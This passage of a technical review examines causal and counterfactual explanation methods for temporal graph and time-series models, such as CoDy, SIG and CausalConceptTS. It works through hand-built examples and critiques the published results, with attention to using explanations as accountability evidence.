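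The good scores of Gem and OrphicX are thin evidence for causal methods in general, though Zhao and Zhang take them as support. Gem's fidelity is 0.5 to 2.7 points higher than that of PGExplainer, which is not presented as causal, and PGExplainer does better on the true labels of Elliptic, with 45.6% against 43.5%. The methods also differ in many ways besides their use of causality.

A model can also have the causal graph built into it, so that it needs no separate explainer. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SIG*, do this for networks stored as timestamped events. SIG predicts whether two nodes will interact and returns the small network on which it based the prediction. Its causal graph treats the rest of the network and unobserved variables as confounders, and unlike DyGNNExplainer it does compute a version of the back-door average:

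P(Y | do(G_s = C_s)) = E_d[ σ(a + b_d) ] ≈ σ( a + E_d[b_d] )

Here C_s is the selected network, a is its contribution to the score, b_d is the contribution of confounder d, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. The approximation averages the scores and then converts the result to a probability, instead of converting each score and averaging the probabilities. This saves a great deal of computing, but it can be far off when the confounders matter much. If a is 2 and b_d is +4 or −4 with equal chance, the exact average is 0.56 and the approximation is 0.88. SIG obtains its confounders by clustering the data, and clusters of recorded events can stand in for an unrecorded common cause only if that cause left traces in the record.

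SIG's explanations have a clear advantage as evidence of how SIG itself makes predictions. It predicts directly from the network it selects, so there is no second model to misdescribe, and training on true labels does no harm. Fang and colleagues argue that explainers applied after training may misstate a model's reasoning, and the accuracies on Elliptic support this. But SIG can't explain a decision that another model has already made, so a bank would have to adopt it before a dispute arose.

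### Later tests

Independent evidence on DyGNNExplainer is scarce. In *CausalSKyHop*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare their own explainer with it and report fidelity 1.3 to 7.1% above existing methods. Their explainer extends the same design to patterns of several nodes but keeps the assumed graph, the masks and the training on true labels, so the comparison doesn't test the causal claim. Their explainer also widens the gap to the target, with accuracy on Elliptic rising to 95.8%, 11.5 points above the target figure in Zhao and Zhang's paper. Wu and colleagues probably copied their figures for DyGNNExplainer, 44.6% and 89.2%, because these match the original figures exactly even though they divided the data differently and averaged ten runs instead of three.

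*DGExplainer* (2025), the conference version of the 2022 method, does not cite DyGNNExplainer, and neither does the overview of dynamic explainers in *DGPExplainer* (Hu, Fan and Li, 2026). In *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, a separate team reproduced the main findings of T-GNNExplainer, which searches for the past events behind a prediction, and examined its explanations in detail. DyGNNExplainer seems to have had no such check, although its code is public. An investigator with access to the target model can still treat DyGNNExplainer's masks as suggestions, and test them by deleting the highlighted payments from the record, running the model again and reporting whether the flag disappears.

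## Predicting the next interaction: which past events had to happen

An investigator who tests an explanation by deleting payments and rerunning the model has to choose which payments to delete. Some explainers automatically search for the events to delete. They work on models that predict whether two parties in a network will interact, such as whether a customer will pay a shop or a student will post in a forum. Such a model takes a list of timestamped events and scores each possible interaction. It predicts an interaction if its score is zero or more and not otherwise.

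### Preserving a prediction or reversing it

T-GNNExplainer and TempME, both from 2023, look for past events that are enough to preserve a prediction. T-GNNExplainer tries subsets of events, using a small neural network to favour events likely to matter. TempME rates motifs, which are small, recurring patterns of events.

*Greedy and CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2024) introduced two methods, GreeDy and CoDy, that look for events whose deletion reverses the prediction. CoDy tries to find the smallest such set. TemGX (2026) also searches for events to delete. According to *From Explanations to Interventions* (Yu and Ha, 2026), it chooses them by their influence in the network and their age.

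The conference paper *CoDy* (Gomm, Qu and Färber, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts that student B will post in the forum Math 2. An explanation that preserves the prediction needs B's post in Math 1, student A's posts in both maths forums, and both students' posts in History 1. The explanation that reverses it needs only B's post in Math 1. Gomm and colleagues write that without this post, the one in Math 2 "would not have occurred". But deleting the Math 1 post shows only that the model would not have predicted the Math 2 post, not what B would have done.

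Their condition for a counterfactual is

p(f(G, ε)) ≠ p(f(G ∖ X, ε))

G is the history up to the moment of prediction, ε is the possible interaction, f is the target's score, and p is the function that turns the score into yes or no. X is the set of deleted events. Gomm and colleagues call X necessary for the prediction, but if the smallest set whose deletion changes the prediction has two events, neither was necessary by itself.

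### Four payments worked by hand

Suppose a model predicts whether Ana will pay a shop on Friday. Its score starts at −2, and the model adds 4 if she has paid the shop before, subtracts 3 if the shop has given her a refund, and adds 3 if someone she has paid has also paid the shop. On Monday Ana paid the shop for a lamp, and on Tuesday the shop refunded her. On Wednesday she paid her friend Ben, and on Thursday Ben paid the shop. The score is −2 + 4 − 3 + 3 = 2, so the model predicts a payment.

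| Deleted | Score | Payment predicted? | Remaining history |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | yes | as recorded |
| Ana's purchase | −2 | no | a refund without a purchase |
| the refund | 5 | yes | plausible |
| Ana's payment to Ben | −1 | no | plausible |
| Ben's payment to the shop | −1 | no | plausible |
| the purchase and the refund | 1 | yes | plausible |

Three of the single deletions reverse the prediction, and each is minimal because it removes only one event. Deleting Ben's payment leaves a history that could have happened, but deleting Ana's purchase leaves a refund for a lamp that nobody bought. If Ana had never bought the lamp, the shop would not have refunded her either, and with both events deleted the model still predicts a payment. So the purchase record is a cause in the model, but it would be wrong to tell Ana that the prediction would have been different if she had not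 bought the lamp.

A search for events that preserve the prediction would also pick the purchase, but for a different reason. With only the purchase in the history, the score is still −2 + 4 = 2.

### How CoDy searches

Each additional event doubles the number of subsets that could be deleted, so CoDy considers only events within k steps of the two parties. Here k is the number of layers in the target model, because each layer typically passes information one step further. CoDy then keeps the most recent of these events, up to 64 in the experiments. Even 64 events have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets.

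The limit can exclude events that matter. TGN, one of the target models in the experiments, keeps a running summary of each node's past, so older events can still affect its score. If CoDy finds no reversal, one may still exist outside the events it considered.

CoDy arranges the possible deletions as a tree. The root is the full history, and each step down the tree deletes one more event. Every round of the search has four steps:

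1. Selection. CoDy starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the most promising branch until it reaches a set of deletions it has not tried. It ranks branches by α × (result so far) + (1 − α) × (a bonus for branches it has rarely visited).
2. Simulation. It deletes the set from the history and reruns the target.
3. Expansion. It divides the shift towards the opposite answer by the size of the original score. A value above 1 means that the prediction has reversed, and CoDy records the set. Otherwise it adds branches that each delete one further event.
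4. Backpropagation. It updates the results of all the branches above, so that each becomes an average over what lies below it.

Gomm and colleagues set α to 2/3 and say this favours exploration, but in their formula this value gives the known result twice the weight of the bonus.

When branches tie, CoDy chooses between them using one of four policies. It can choose at random, take the most recent event first, or take the event nearest to the two parties first, using recency to break ties. Under the fourth policy, called event-impact, CoDy first deletes each event on its own and ranks the events by how much each deletion changes the score.

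In Ana's case, if CoDy tries the most recent event first, it would start with Ben's payment to the shop. Deleting it shifts the score by 3, and 3 / 2 = 1.5, so the prediction reverses. CoDy then ignores larger sets and tries the other single events. Ana's payment to Ben also gets 1.5, the refund gets 0 because deleting it strengthens the prediction, and the purchase gets 4 / 2 = 2. Among sets of equal size that reverse the prediction, CoDy returns the one with the largest shift, so it would name the purchase. Deleting the purchase leaves the impossible refund, but CoDy never checks for this during the search.

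GreeDy is simpler. It tries up to ten deletions, keeps the one that shifts the score most, and continues from there until the prediction reverses or no deletion helps. In an example by Gomm and colleagues, the score falls from 2.854 to 1.996, 0.816 and finally −0.052, and GreeDy returns the three deleted events. It doesn't check whether deleting the third event and only one of the others would also have reversed the prediction.

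### How often the search succeeds

Gomm and colleagues tested the methods on private messages between students, posts in student forums, and edits to Wikipedia. They allowed CoDy up to 300 rounds for each prediction. The table gives the percentage of TGN's predictions that reversed when the researchers deleted the events in the explanation.

| Method | Messages, correct | Messages, wrong | Forums, correct | Forums, wrong | Wikipedia, correct | Wikipedia, wrong |
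|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-GNNExplainer | 10 | 25 | 5 | 28 | 5 | 22 |
| GreeDy, nearest first | 20 | 38 | 46 | 30 | 14 | 39 |
| CoDy, nearest first | 20 | 41 | 44 | 36 | 18 | 53 |
| CoDy, event-impact | 17 | 42 | 40 | 41 | 16 | 54 |

CoDy fails to reverse most predictions, except for the wrong ones on Wikipedia. When it fails, it returns the set of past events whose deletion shifted the score furthest. This set may still be informative, but an expert who presents CoDy's output has to say whether the deletion reversed the prediction or only weakened it.

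Wrong predictions on messages and Wikipedia are much easier to reverse than correct ones. Gomm and colleagues suggest that the model has misread part of the past in these cases, so removing the misleading events corrects it. Wrong predictions may also have scores nearer to zero, so that a smaller shift would reverse them. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, but CoDy would have found the source of the error only if the first is right.

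T-GNNExplainer does poorly in this table partly because it isn't designed to find reversals. On its own task, preserving correct predictions, it succeeds in 82% of cases for messages, 57% for forums and 90% for Wikipedia. CoDy with the nearest event first reaches 72%, 69% and 91%, and uses a far smaller share of the candidate events.

The corresponding figures for wrong predictions are close to useless. A version of GreeDy that ranks events at random and keeps about 2% of them still preserves 93 to 99% of wrong predictions. This is probably because most wrong predictions are "no interaction", which the model would also predict from an almost empty history.

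The best-known figure for CoDy is hard to trace. In their abstract, Qu and colleagues claim an "up to 59% higher success rate" in finding counterfactuals than GreeDy and existing factual methods, though the only factual method they tested was T-GNNExplainer. The 59% is a relative gain over these two methods, not a share of predictions reversed, but no reported result matches it. It isn't the largest gain over either method. When the best version of each method is compared, CoDy's largest gain over GreeDy is 38%, on wrong predictions on the Wikipedia data, while its gains over T-GNNExplainer range from 46% to several hundred per cent.

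The 2025 abstract drops the claim and reports a gain of 16% over the strongest rival, GreeDy with the nearest event first. This gain is also relative, and the measure behind it runs from 0 to 1 and rewards reversals with few deletions. CoDy leads on it by about 0.04 on average. CoDy also takes more computation. Qu and colleagues report 236 to 288 runs of the target model per explanation for CoDy with this policy, and 22 to 58 for GreeDy. The lead also depends on the target model. On a second model, TGAT, GreeDy reversed 38% of correct message predictions and the best version of CoDy reversed 32%.

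Qu and colleagues also compared which events the methods selected to explain correct Wikipedia predictions. T-GNNExplainer's selections differed markedly from those of GreeDy and CoDy. Two experts could therefore each use their tool correctly and still show a court different events as the explanation of the same prediction.

### Replacing events instead of deleting them

Deletion can also cut a network into disconnected pieces. Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, avoid this by replacing an event with an average one between the same two parties. The replacement has the average features of all events and precedes the prediction by the average gap between events. They estimate a Shapley value for every event from many such replacements. These values show how much each event raised or lowered the score, whereas T-GNNExplainer returns only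 a set of events and TempME only their importance.

This can produce a very different explanation from CoDy's. If we replace Ana's purchase with an average payment from her to the shop, she has still paid the shop, so the model still adds 4. Replacing any of the other three events in this way also leaves the score unchanged, so all four get a Shapley value of zero, although deleting any one of them changes the score. Deleting the purchase shows what the model would predict if the purchase were missing from the record, which is what a customer who denies having made a payment needs to know. The Shapley value shows what difference it made that the purchase was this one and not an average one, so it is the answer needed by someone who suspects that the model reacted to the amount or the time.

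Sussek and Heindorf also divide each event's value among its features, its timing and its role in passing on information from more distant parts of the network. They use Owen values, which extend Shapley values to grouped inputs, so the parts add up to the event's value. This division led them to discover that a commonly used implementation of TGAT extracted event timestamps incorrectly. Such a finding is more useful as accountability evidence than a ranking of events, because others can confirm the fault in the code and find out who wrote that code.

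Sussek and Heindorf report that their explainers match or outperform T-GNNExplainer and TempME on data from online courses, Wikipedia and Reddit. For this comparison, they replaced T-GNNExplainer's trained guide with random choices so that it would work with more types of target, which may have weakened T-GNNExplainer. They didn't include CoDy in the comparison.

### Asking for a particular alternative

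When a model predicts one partner out of thousands, changing its prediction shows only that it could have predicted a different one. Yu and Ha specify the alternative in advance. If the model originally predicts A, the edited history must make it predict B, and any other result counts as a failure.

They removed or moved only events that supported A, without aiming for B, and measured how often the prediction became B. When the prediction changed in a network of interactions, it changed to the model's second choice in 44.3% of cases and to its fifth choice in 3.6%. In networks of dated facts, such as "X consulted Y", the figures were 91.8% and zero.

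Besides deleting events, Yu and Ha allow adding them, redirecting them to another party and moving them in time. In a network of dated facts, an edit can also change the type of relation. An explanation may contain at most two edits. The three stages of their method are diagnosis, synthesis and verification by replay. Suppose Ana's model ranks several shops, and someone wants to know what would have made it predict the bakery.

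Diagnosis uses the model's own rules to identify the events that supported the predicted shop or counted against the bakery. It also identifies any rule that would have favoured the bakery if one more condition had been met. The rule about friends is one example, because Ana has paid Ben but Ben has not paid the bakery.

Synthesis turns the missing condition into candidate edits. One could add a payment from Ben to the bakery, redirect his Thursday payment from the shop to the bakery, or delete an event that supported the shop.

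To verify the edits, the method reruns the unchanged model on each edited history, then tries pairs of the most promising edits. An edit succeeds only if the model ranks the bakery first, not just above the original shop.

In one real case from an online course, the model predicted that a student would next open item 5993, and the named alternative was item 6659. Deleting one earlier interaction with a third item lowered 5993's score from 4.46 to 3.12 and raised 6659's from 2.13 to 3.57.

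The method requires a model that predicts from explicit rules and events that one can look up. Yu and Ha applied it to LiFTER, their own model for interactions, and to TLogic, which forecasts dated facts. They compared the method with a procedure that proposes other parties and times without consulting the rules. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reached the named alternative.

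| Data | Without the rules | With the rules | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.7 | 22.3 | 13.7 |
| Reddit | 7.7 | 34.3 | 26.7 |
| Online courses | 33.7 | 68.3 | 34.7 |
| LastFM (music) | 28.3 | 50.3 | 22.0 |
| ICEWS14 (political events) | 14.7 | 74.7 | 60.0 |
| ICEWS18 (political events) | 8.0 | 91.3 | 83.3 |

Each row covers 100 predictions, with the model's second, fifth and tenth choices as the alternatives for each. Both procedures could propose up to 32 single edits of the same kinds, and the same search followed. With only four proposals, using the rules did worse on LastFM, at 7.7% against 10.3%. In the two rows for political events, the alternative came first in a ranking that further rules might have changed, because TLogic stops applying rules once it has enough candidates.

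These gains show that a model's rules help to find good edits when one can test only a few. They are not gains over CoDy or TemGX, which have a different aim. In a separate comparison on interaction networks, Yu and Ha pooled the proposals and let a simple search rerun the model on each single edit. This search succeeded more often than their own method, for example in 66.6% of cases against 57.0% on LastFM, but it needed four to five times as many runs. For a single disputed decision, an investigator can usually do the extra runs.

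### Edited histories that could not have happened

Allowing more kinds of edits also allows more histories that could not have happened. Yu and Ha require that an edited event precede the prediction and involve parties included in the model, but this permits a payment between strangers. They therefore checked how many of their results would remain under stricter rules. Across all six datasets, 1,039 of 1,800 attempts had reached the named alternative. Forbidding added events leaves 790 of these. Allowing a new pairing only when the same parties (and, for dated facts, the same relation) had occurred together before leaves 338, about a third. Yu and Ha only filtered the existing proposals, so a new search under the stricter rule might find more.

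Previous occurrence is also a weak test of plausibility. A deletion creates no new pairing, so the refund for Ana's missing purchase would pass.

Moving an event to another date also passes, and one of Yu and Ha's examples shows how odd the result can be. TLogic had to forecast whom the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah al-Sisi would consult on 28 September 2018. It ranked Moon Jae-in first and the recorded answer, Benjamin Netanyahu, ninth. On 24 September, according to the data, Netanyahu expressed an intention to meet or negotiate with al-Sisi. When Yu and Ha moved this event to 27 September, Netanyahu rose to first place, but when they moved it to 25 or 26 September, he stayed ninth. According to the news report they cite, the two men met on the night of 26 September, so the successful edit has Netanyahu expressing his intention the day after the meeting. The edit shows that TLogic gives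 great weight to what happened the day before, but it is a poor explanation of what could have led to the consultation.

### Checking an edit in a simulator

Replay can't reveal an edit that works only in the model, because the method returns an edit only if the model then predicts the desired outcome. Yu and Ha therefore also checked edits with Pulse, a program that simulates the physiology of injured people. They trained LiFTER on simulated casualties to predict whether a patient would be alive after 75 minutes, given the patient's condition, injuries and any treatment. Eight casualties in the test set died without treatment, and LiFTER predicted seven of these deaths. For six of the seven, the method found a treatment and a time to give it that changed LiFTER's prediction to survival. When Yu and Ha ran new Pulse simulations with those treatments at those times, five of the six patients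 survived.

This check is stronger than replay because Pulse doesn't use LiFTER's scores or parameters, so its results can contradict LiFTER's. Pulse also computes every later state of the body after a tourniquet alters blood loss, whereas an edited payment record keeps its later events even if they no longer make sense. The study leaves vital signs measured after treatment out of LiFTER's input to avoid the same problem there.

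In one case the result was not in the existing data either. A patient with a severe leg wound died after 15 minutes, and the earliest tourniquet in the previous simulations was applied too late, at 15.67 minutes. The method proposed applying one at half a minute, and the patient survived when this was simulated in Pulse.

The sixth patient had a liver haemorrhage and died after 64 minutes without treatment. LiFTER predicted survival if someone packed the wound at 6.5 minutes, and replay alone would have counted this case as a success, but in Pulse the patient's circulation collapsed before minute 29. Earlier simulations with the same treatment at about 16, 34 and 53 minutes had all ended in survival. Yu and Ha do not identify the cause. LiFTER may have been wrong, or the new simulation may have started from a different state or applied the treatment differently.

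Agreement between LiFTER and Pulse still doesn't prove anything about real patients. LiFTER learned from Pulse simulations, so if Pulse misrepresents how people bleed, LiFTER has probably learned the same mistake and will agree with Pulse anyway. Five survivals out of six is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 36% and 99%. Yu and Ha don't report how often an arbitrary suitable treatment before death would have saved these patients. If most tourniquets would have saved them, the five survivals are weak evidence that the method chose the time well.

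A simulator could support a claim about the world if researchers had tested it against real cases of the same kind. Physiologists have well-studied equations for blood loss, but an investigator who wanted to know whether Ana would really have stayed away from the shop would need a comparable model of how she decides where to spend her money.

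## Classifying heart signals and drought records: replacing a segment of the past

A payment history is still usable after an analyst deletes a payment, but a heart recording classifier needs a value at every moment, so any part of the signal that is removed must be replaced. A flat line may itself look like a sign of disease. In *CausalConceptTS*, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024) instead fill the gap with a realistic segment from a generative model. They argue that common explainers reveal only associations, whereas their method measures a causal effect on the classification.

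### How the method fills a gap

The method first divides each series into segments of different types. For electrocardiograms (ECGs), published annotations split every heartbeat into six parts: P-wave, PQ-segment, QRS complex, ST-segment, T-wave and TP-segment. For electroencephalograms (EEGs), software assigns each moment to one of four microstates, which are brief patterns of activity across the scalp. Drought records have no established parts, so Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff used a clustering algorithm to group similar weather data into five types, A to E.

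The method then removes all segments of one type together, such as every T-wave. This suits a repetitive signal because, if only one T-wave were missing, a generative model could copy it from the next beat, and the removal would show nothing. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) demonstrates the problem on artificial, periodic body movements whose correct Shapley values can be calculated. Its error measure is 0 when an explainer's values correlate perfectly with the correct ones and 1 when they are uncorrelated. One explainer had an error of 0.87 when it hid one stretch of time at a time, but 0.22 when it hid one joint throughout the movement.

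A diffusion model fills the gap. During training, random noise gradually replaces known segments, and the model learns to reverse the process. To fill a gap, it starts from pure noise and removes it in 200 steps, guided by the rest of the recording. Each random start gives a different filling. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff generated 40 fillings per recording, although the results stabilized after about 15.

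The ECGs require three such models: one trained on all recordings, one only on those from patients with an infarction, and one only on those from healthy people.

### Two scores for the same segment

Let x be the recording, r the part that remains after the removal, s a filling and f the probability that the classifier gives to infarction. The associational score is

log₂ f(x) − log₂ E[ f(r, s) ], with s drawn from p(s | r)

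and the causal score is

log₂ E[ f(r, s) ], with s drawn from p(s | r, D*), − log₂ E[ f(r, s) ], with s drawn from p(s | r, D⁰)

E is the average over the fillings. D* is the recording's own class, here infarction, and D⁰ is a baseline class, here healthy. The associational score compares the real recording with fillings learned from everyone, while the causal score compares infarction fillings with healthy ones. Because of the logarithm, a score of 1 means the probability doubles.

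In an illustrative example, two patients with infarctions have identical recordings except for their T-waves. For both, the classifier gives an average probability of infarction of 0.8 with infarction T-waves and 0.4 with healthy ones. The rest of the recording looks so much like an infarction that 90% of the fillings learned from everyone are infarction T-waves, so the average probability over these fillings is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

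| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the real T-waves | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With infarction fillings | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With healthy fillings | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With fillings learned from everyone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Causal score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Associational score | 0.07 | −0.34 |

Patient 1's associational score is tiny because the rest of the recording already indicates an infarction, so the filling is usually of the same type as the segment it replaces. Patient 2's score is negative because her T-waves indicate an infarction less strongly than the fillings do.

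Both patients get the same causal score because its formula does not include their real T-waves. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff expect the average output over infarction fillings to be close to the output for the real recording, but this fails for anyone whose T-waves are unusual. The causal score measures the effect that infarction T-waves typically have in a recording like patient 2's. Comparing her real recording with healthy fillings gives log₂(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.58, which better explains why the classifier gave her 0.6.

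The method has a worse problem with false alarms. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff set D* to the recording's true label. When the classifier wrongly diagnoses a healthy person with an infarction, D* and D⁰ are both "healthy", so every segment gets a causal score of zero. An investigator could set D* to the predicted class instead, but the formula would still leave out the segment that misled the classifier.

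Their main argument for the causal score also doesn't apply to this associational score. They point out that if a classifier uses only one of two correlated features, associational attributions credit the other as well. Conditional Shapley values do this, as the two road sensors showed, but this score is zero for any segment the classifier ignores, because replacing that segment can't change the output. The risk with this score is that a segment the classifier relies on gets almost no credit, because the generative model can reconstruct it from the rest of the data.

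### Drought, infarction and schizophrenia

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff tested both scores on three tasks. The first is to predict from six months of daily weather whether the coming week will bring drought. The second is to distinguish an infarction of the heart's lower wall from a healthy heart, using the public ECG collection PTB-XL. The third is to distinguish patients with paranoid schizophrenia from healthy controls.

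They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. To check that the segments differ between classes, they also trained a simpler classifier on the segments' summary statistics, such as mean and length. The table shows 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Channels | Segment types | Segment statistics alone | Classifier to be explained |
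|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 18 weather variables | 5 | 0.745 (0.741–0.748) | 0.894 (0.892–0.896) |
| Infarction | 12 leads | 6 | 0.929 (0.913–0.944) | 0.972 (0.962–0.980) |
| Schizophrenia | 16 EEG channels | 4 | 0.825 (0.768–0.879) | 0.967 (0.943–0.985) |

They then averaged each score over all test cases of the positive class, and resampled these cases 1,000 times to obtain an interval. They called an effect significant if its interval excluded zero. The intervals reflect how much the cases vary, but not how much the results would change with a differently trained generative model. With 72 combinations of lead and ECG segment, three or four would appear significant by chance even if none had an effect.

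In the drought task, precipitation has the largest positive causal score, while its associational score is negative for several segment types. The positive score is plausible, since it means that rainfall typical of droughts raises the predicted chance of drought. The causal scores are also positive for humidity, dew point and wet-bulb temperature in type E, and for three measures of wind speed at 50 metres in type A. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff cite research that confirms the importance of all these variables, but studies that find a variable useful for forecasting drought don't show how this classifier uses it.

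Both scores indicate that the QRS complex in leads II, III and aVF raises the predicted probability of an infarction. This fits medical knowledge, because an infarction can leave longer and deeper Q-waves there. The scores differ for the T-wave in lead III, where the causal score is significantly positive and the associational score is significantly negative. The P-wave has positive causal scores in leads I, II and III, but its associational score is positive only in lead II and negative in lead III.

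Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff favor the causal score for the T-wave because high T-waves can indicate an infarction. But the 1947 article they cite is about the earliest stage of an infarction. A positive score also means only that T-waves like those of the infarction patients, whatever their shape, raise the predicted probability of an infarction more than healthy T-waves do, so it does not show that high T-waves raise it.

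Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff report that in the schizophrenia task, the causal scores for whole microstates match earlier findings on all four, while the associational scores miss some. For single channels, they found no earlier research to compare with, and the associational scores look random. The agreement on whole microstates is weak support for the method, however, because the earlier findings concern how long microstates last, how often they occur and how much of the recording they cover. The method keeps the boundaries between segments fixed and replaces only the signal within them, so it can't detect an effect of duration or frequency.

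### Why the signs differ

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff take the differences between the scores as a warning against inferring causation from association. But for a single recording, the two scores can't have opposite signs if the generative models are perfect and the real segment has the same effect as the average infarction filling. The fillings learned from everyone mix infarction and healthy ones, so the associational score must lie between zero and the causal score, as it does for patient 1.

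Opposite signs must come from something else. One possible source is the logarithm, which lowers the score for low probabilities more than it raises it for high ones. Suppose four out of five patients like those in the example get a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gets 0.04. The average probability is still 0.8, but the average associational score is −0.54. The causal score avoids this effect because it takes the logarithm only after averaging. Errors in the generative models are another possible source. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff don't separate these explanations, so the reversed sign for the T-wave in lead III doesn't show that a non-causal correlation produced the associational score.

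### When a filling counts as an intervention

Both scores come from altering the input and rerunning an unchanged classifier, so both are interventions within the model. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) makes the same point about CXPlain, an explainer with a "causal objective", describing it as causal only in the sense that all removal methods are.

*CausalConceptTS* also makes a claim about the disease. In its structural causal model, the disease determines the signal in each segment, and the signal determines the classifier's output. The causal score is supposed to measure how setting the disease to "infarction" instead of "healthy" affects that output through one type of segment. To calculate it, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff replace p(s | r, do(D = D⁰)) with p(s | r, D⁰), which they estimate from people who happen to be healthy.

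This substitution fails when fixed characteristics of the patient, such as age, influence both the disease and the signal. Their causal graph includes these characteristics, but their method treats them as noise instead of modeling them explicitly. Suppose old age flattens the T-wave and infarction doesn't affect it. Three quarters of the infarction patients are old, compared with one quarter of the healthy group, and the classifier outputs 0.8 for flat T-waves and 0.4 for others. If the rest of the recording doesn't reveal age, the classifier's average output is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 with infarction fillings and 0.5 with healthy ones. The causal score is log₂(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.49, although the disease has no effect on the T-wave.

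An analyst who knows the patients' ages could correct this by drawing both kinds of filling from people of the same age. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a possible remedy for unrecorded confounders. It distinguishes ordinary conditional generation from generation under an intervention, and builds a version of the back-door formula into the diffusion process, using a set of learned "environments" in place of the unrecorded confounders. The paper reports accurate counterfactuals for artificial data, but for real data it can only show examples that look reasonable, because nobody can observe the true counterfactuals.

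This matters if an expert says that the disease produced the diagnosis through the T-wave, but not if an investigator only wants to know how the classifier responds to healthy-looking T-waves.

### Recordings that no patient could have

Filling a gap in a sick patient's recording with a healthy segment creates a hybrid. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff acknowledge that the classifier then receives a signal slightly outside what it was trained on, and that the healthy model has to complete a sick patient's recording although it was trained only on healthy people. They also mention left bundle branch block, a disorder that widens the QRS complex. With fixed boundaries, a healthy QRS complex would have to fill a gap that is too wide for it.

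Scoring single leads introduces a further contradiction. Lead II of an ECG always equals the sum of leads I and III, because the three measure voltages between the same electrodes. When the method replaces the T-wave in lead III alone, the generative model receives no information from the other leads at that moment, and the method then restores their original values. The resulting recording generally breaks this rule, so no patient could have produced it. This affects the scores on which the disputed T-wave result depends.

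Papillon and colleagues show that the quality of the fillings matters a lot. On three artificial datasets without periodic patterns, one learned model gave errors of 0.10 to 0.16, and another gave errors of 0.29 to 0.41. Overall, the second model did no better than copying the missing values from other recordings, which gave errors of 0.28 to 0.41. The researchers did not test class-specific diffusion models.

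For real ECGs, also from PTB-XL, the correct attributions are unknown, and two standard tests ranked the methods differently. The first measures how well attributions correlate with the drop in the classifier's output when parts of the signal are hidden. Copying from other recordings scored 0.91 and the better learned model 0.85. The second removes the parts with the highest attributions first and measures how far the output falls. On this test, the learned model scored 0.59 and copying 0.18. In both tests, each explainer filled the hidden or removed parts with its own replacements, so a high score doesn't show that the replacements were realistic.

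### Compared with what?

A causal score depends on both the segment and the baseline class. In the illustrative example, substituting healthy T-waves lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4. If substituting T-waves from patients with another heart disease lowered it only to 0.7, the causal score would fall from 1 to 0.19. Both scores would be correct, but a doctor choosing between the two diseases would need the second.

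Other medical explainers require the same choice. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares simple baselines, such as zeros, blurred images and random noise, with an artificial "normal case" that a diffusion model generates for each patient. A normal case makes medical sense when the question is why the classifier did not classify someone as healthy. Zero may have no medical meaning, but two experts who use it will get the same result. With a generated baseline, they need the same trained diffusion model and random numbers to do so, and accountability evidence would have to include both.

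### Changing the past to reach a desired forecast

*CausalConceptTS* fills the gap according to the baseline, whatever the classifier then predicts. *ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the desired forecast. The user specifies a range for each step of the forecast, and a neural network searches for a small change to the input that brings the forecast into those ranges. The forecasting model stays fixed.

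ConTex changes each reading by a mask weight multiplied by a strength, which may be positive or negative. If the mask is 0.9 for six o'clock yesterday evening and the strength is −50 megawatts, ConTex lowers that reading by 45 megawatts. Training rewards forecasts within the range and penalises large or numerous changes. After training, ConTex needs about 0.007 seconds per case. ForecastCF, an earlier method that runs a new search for every case, took 32 to 108 seconds on one dataset.

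Voets and colleagues tested four forecasting models on four datasets. With the N-HiTS model on hourly electricity data, ConTex brought 94% of the forecast steps into the desired range and left 77% of the input unchanged. ForecastCF brought 76% of the steps into range and left 28% of the input unchanged. But ForecastCF's changes were smaller in total, at a distance of 14.2 from the original input compared with 20.3 for ConTex.

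The most revealing comparison is with a procedure that searches the existing data for a similar series whose forecast falls within the range. Averaged over all 16 combinations of dataset and model, this search brought 89.1% of the steps into the range, compared with 91.0% for ConTex. ConTex was clearly better in eight combinations, about equal in three and worse in five. The search has the advantage that its series really occurred, whereas Voets and colleagues concede that ConTex does not enforce plausibility.

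The ConTex paper presents its results as guidance for decisions, for example on how an operator should adjust electricity demand to avoid a peak. But ConTex changes past readings, which for the electricity data cover the 288 hours before the forecast, and an operator cannot change past consumption. If the operator reduces today's consumption instead, the effect depends on the grid and its customers, which ConTex does not model. Changing the past readings does cause the model's forecast to change, and this may help to show that a forecast depended heavily on a few recent readings, one of which could have been faulty.

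### Events that are both necessary and sufficient

*CausalConceptTS* replaces one type of segment at a time, so it can miss segments that are each enough for a diagnosis on their own. *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests a part of the past for both sufficiency and necessity. Its method, CFF, works on sequences of events that each have a time and a type, such as retweets by ordinary or famous users. CFF divides the past into an explanation and a remainder, and deletes one to test the other.

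The model being explained predicts a probability distribution over future events, not a single answer that a deletion could reverse. CFF therefore uses perplexity, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the events that actually followed. Suppose the perplexity is 9 with the full history. With the usual thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, it may rise to at most 10 when the model gets only the explanation, and must rise to at least 18 when the model gets only the rest of the history. CFF looks for the smallest set of events that meets both conditions.

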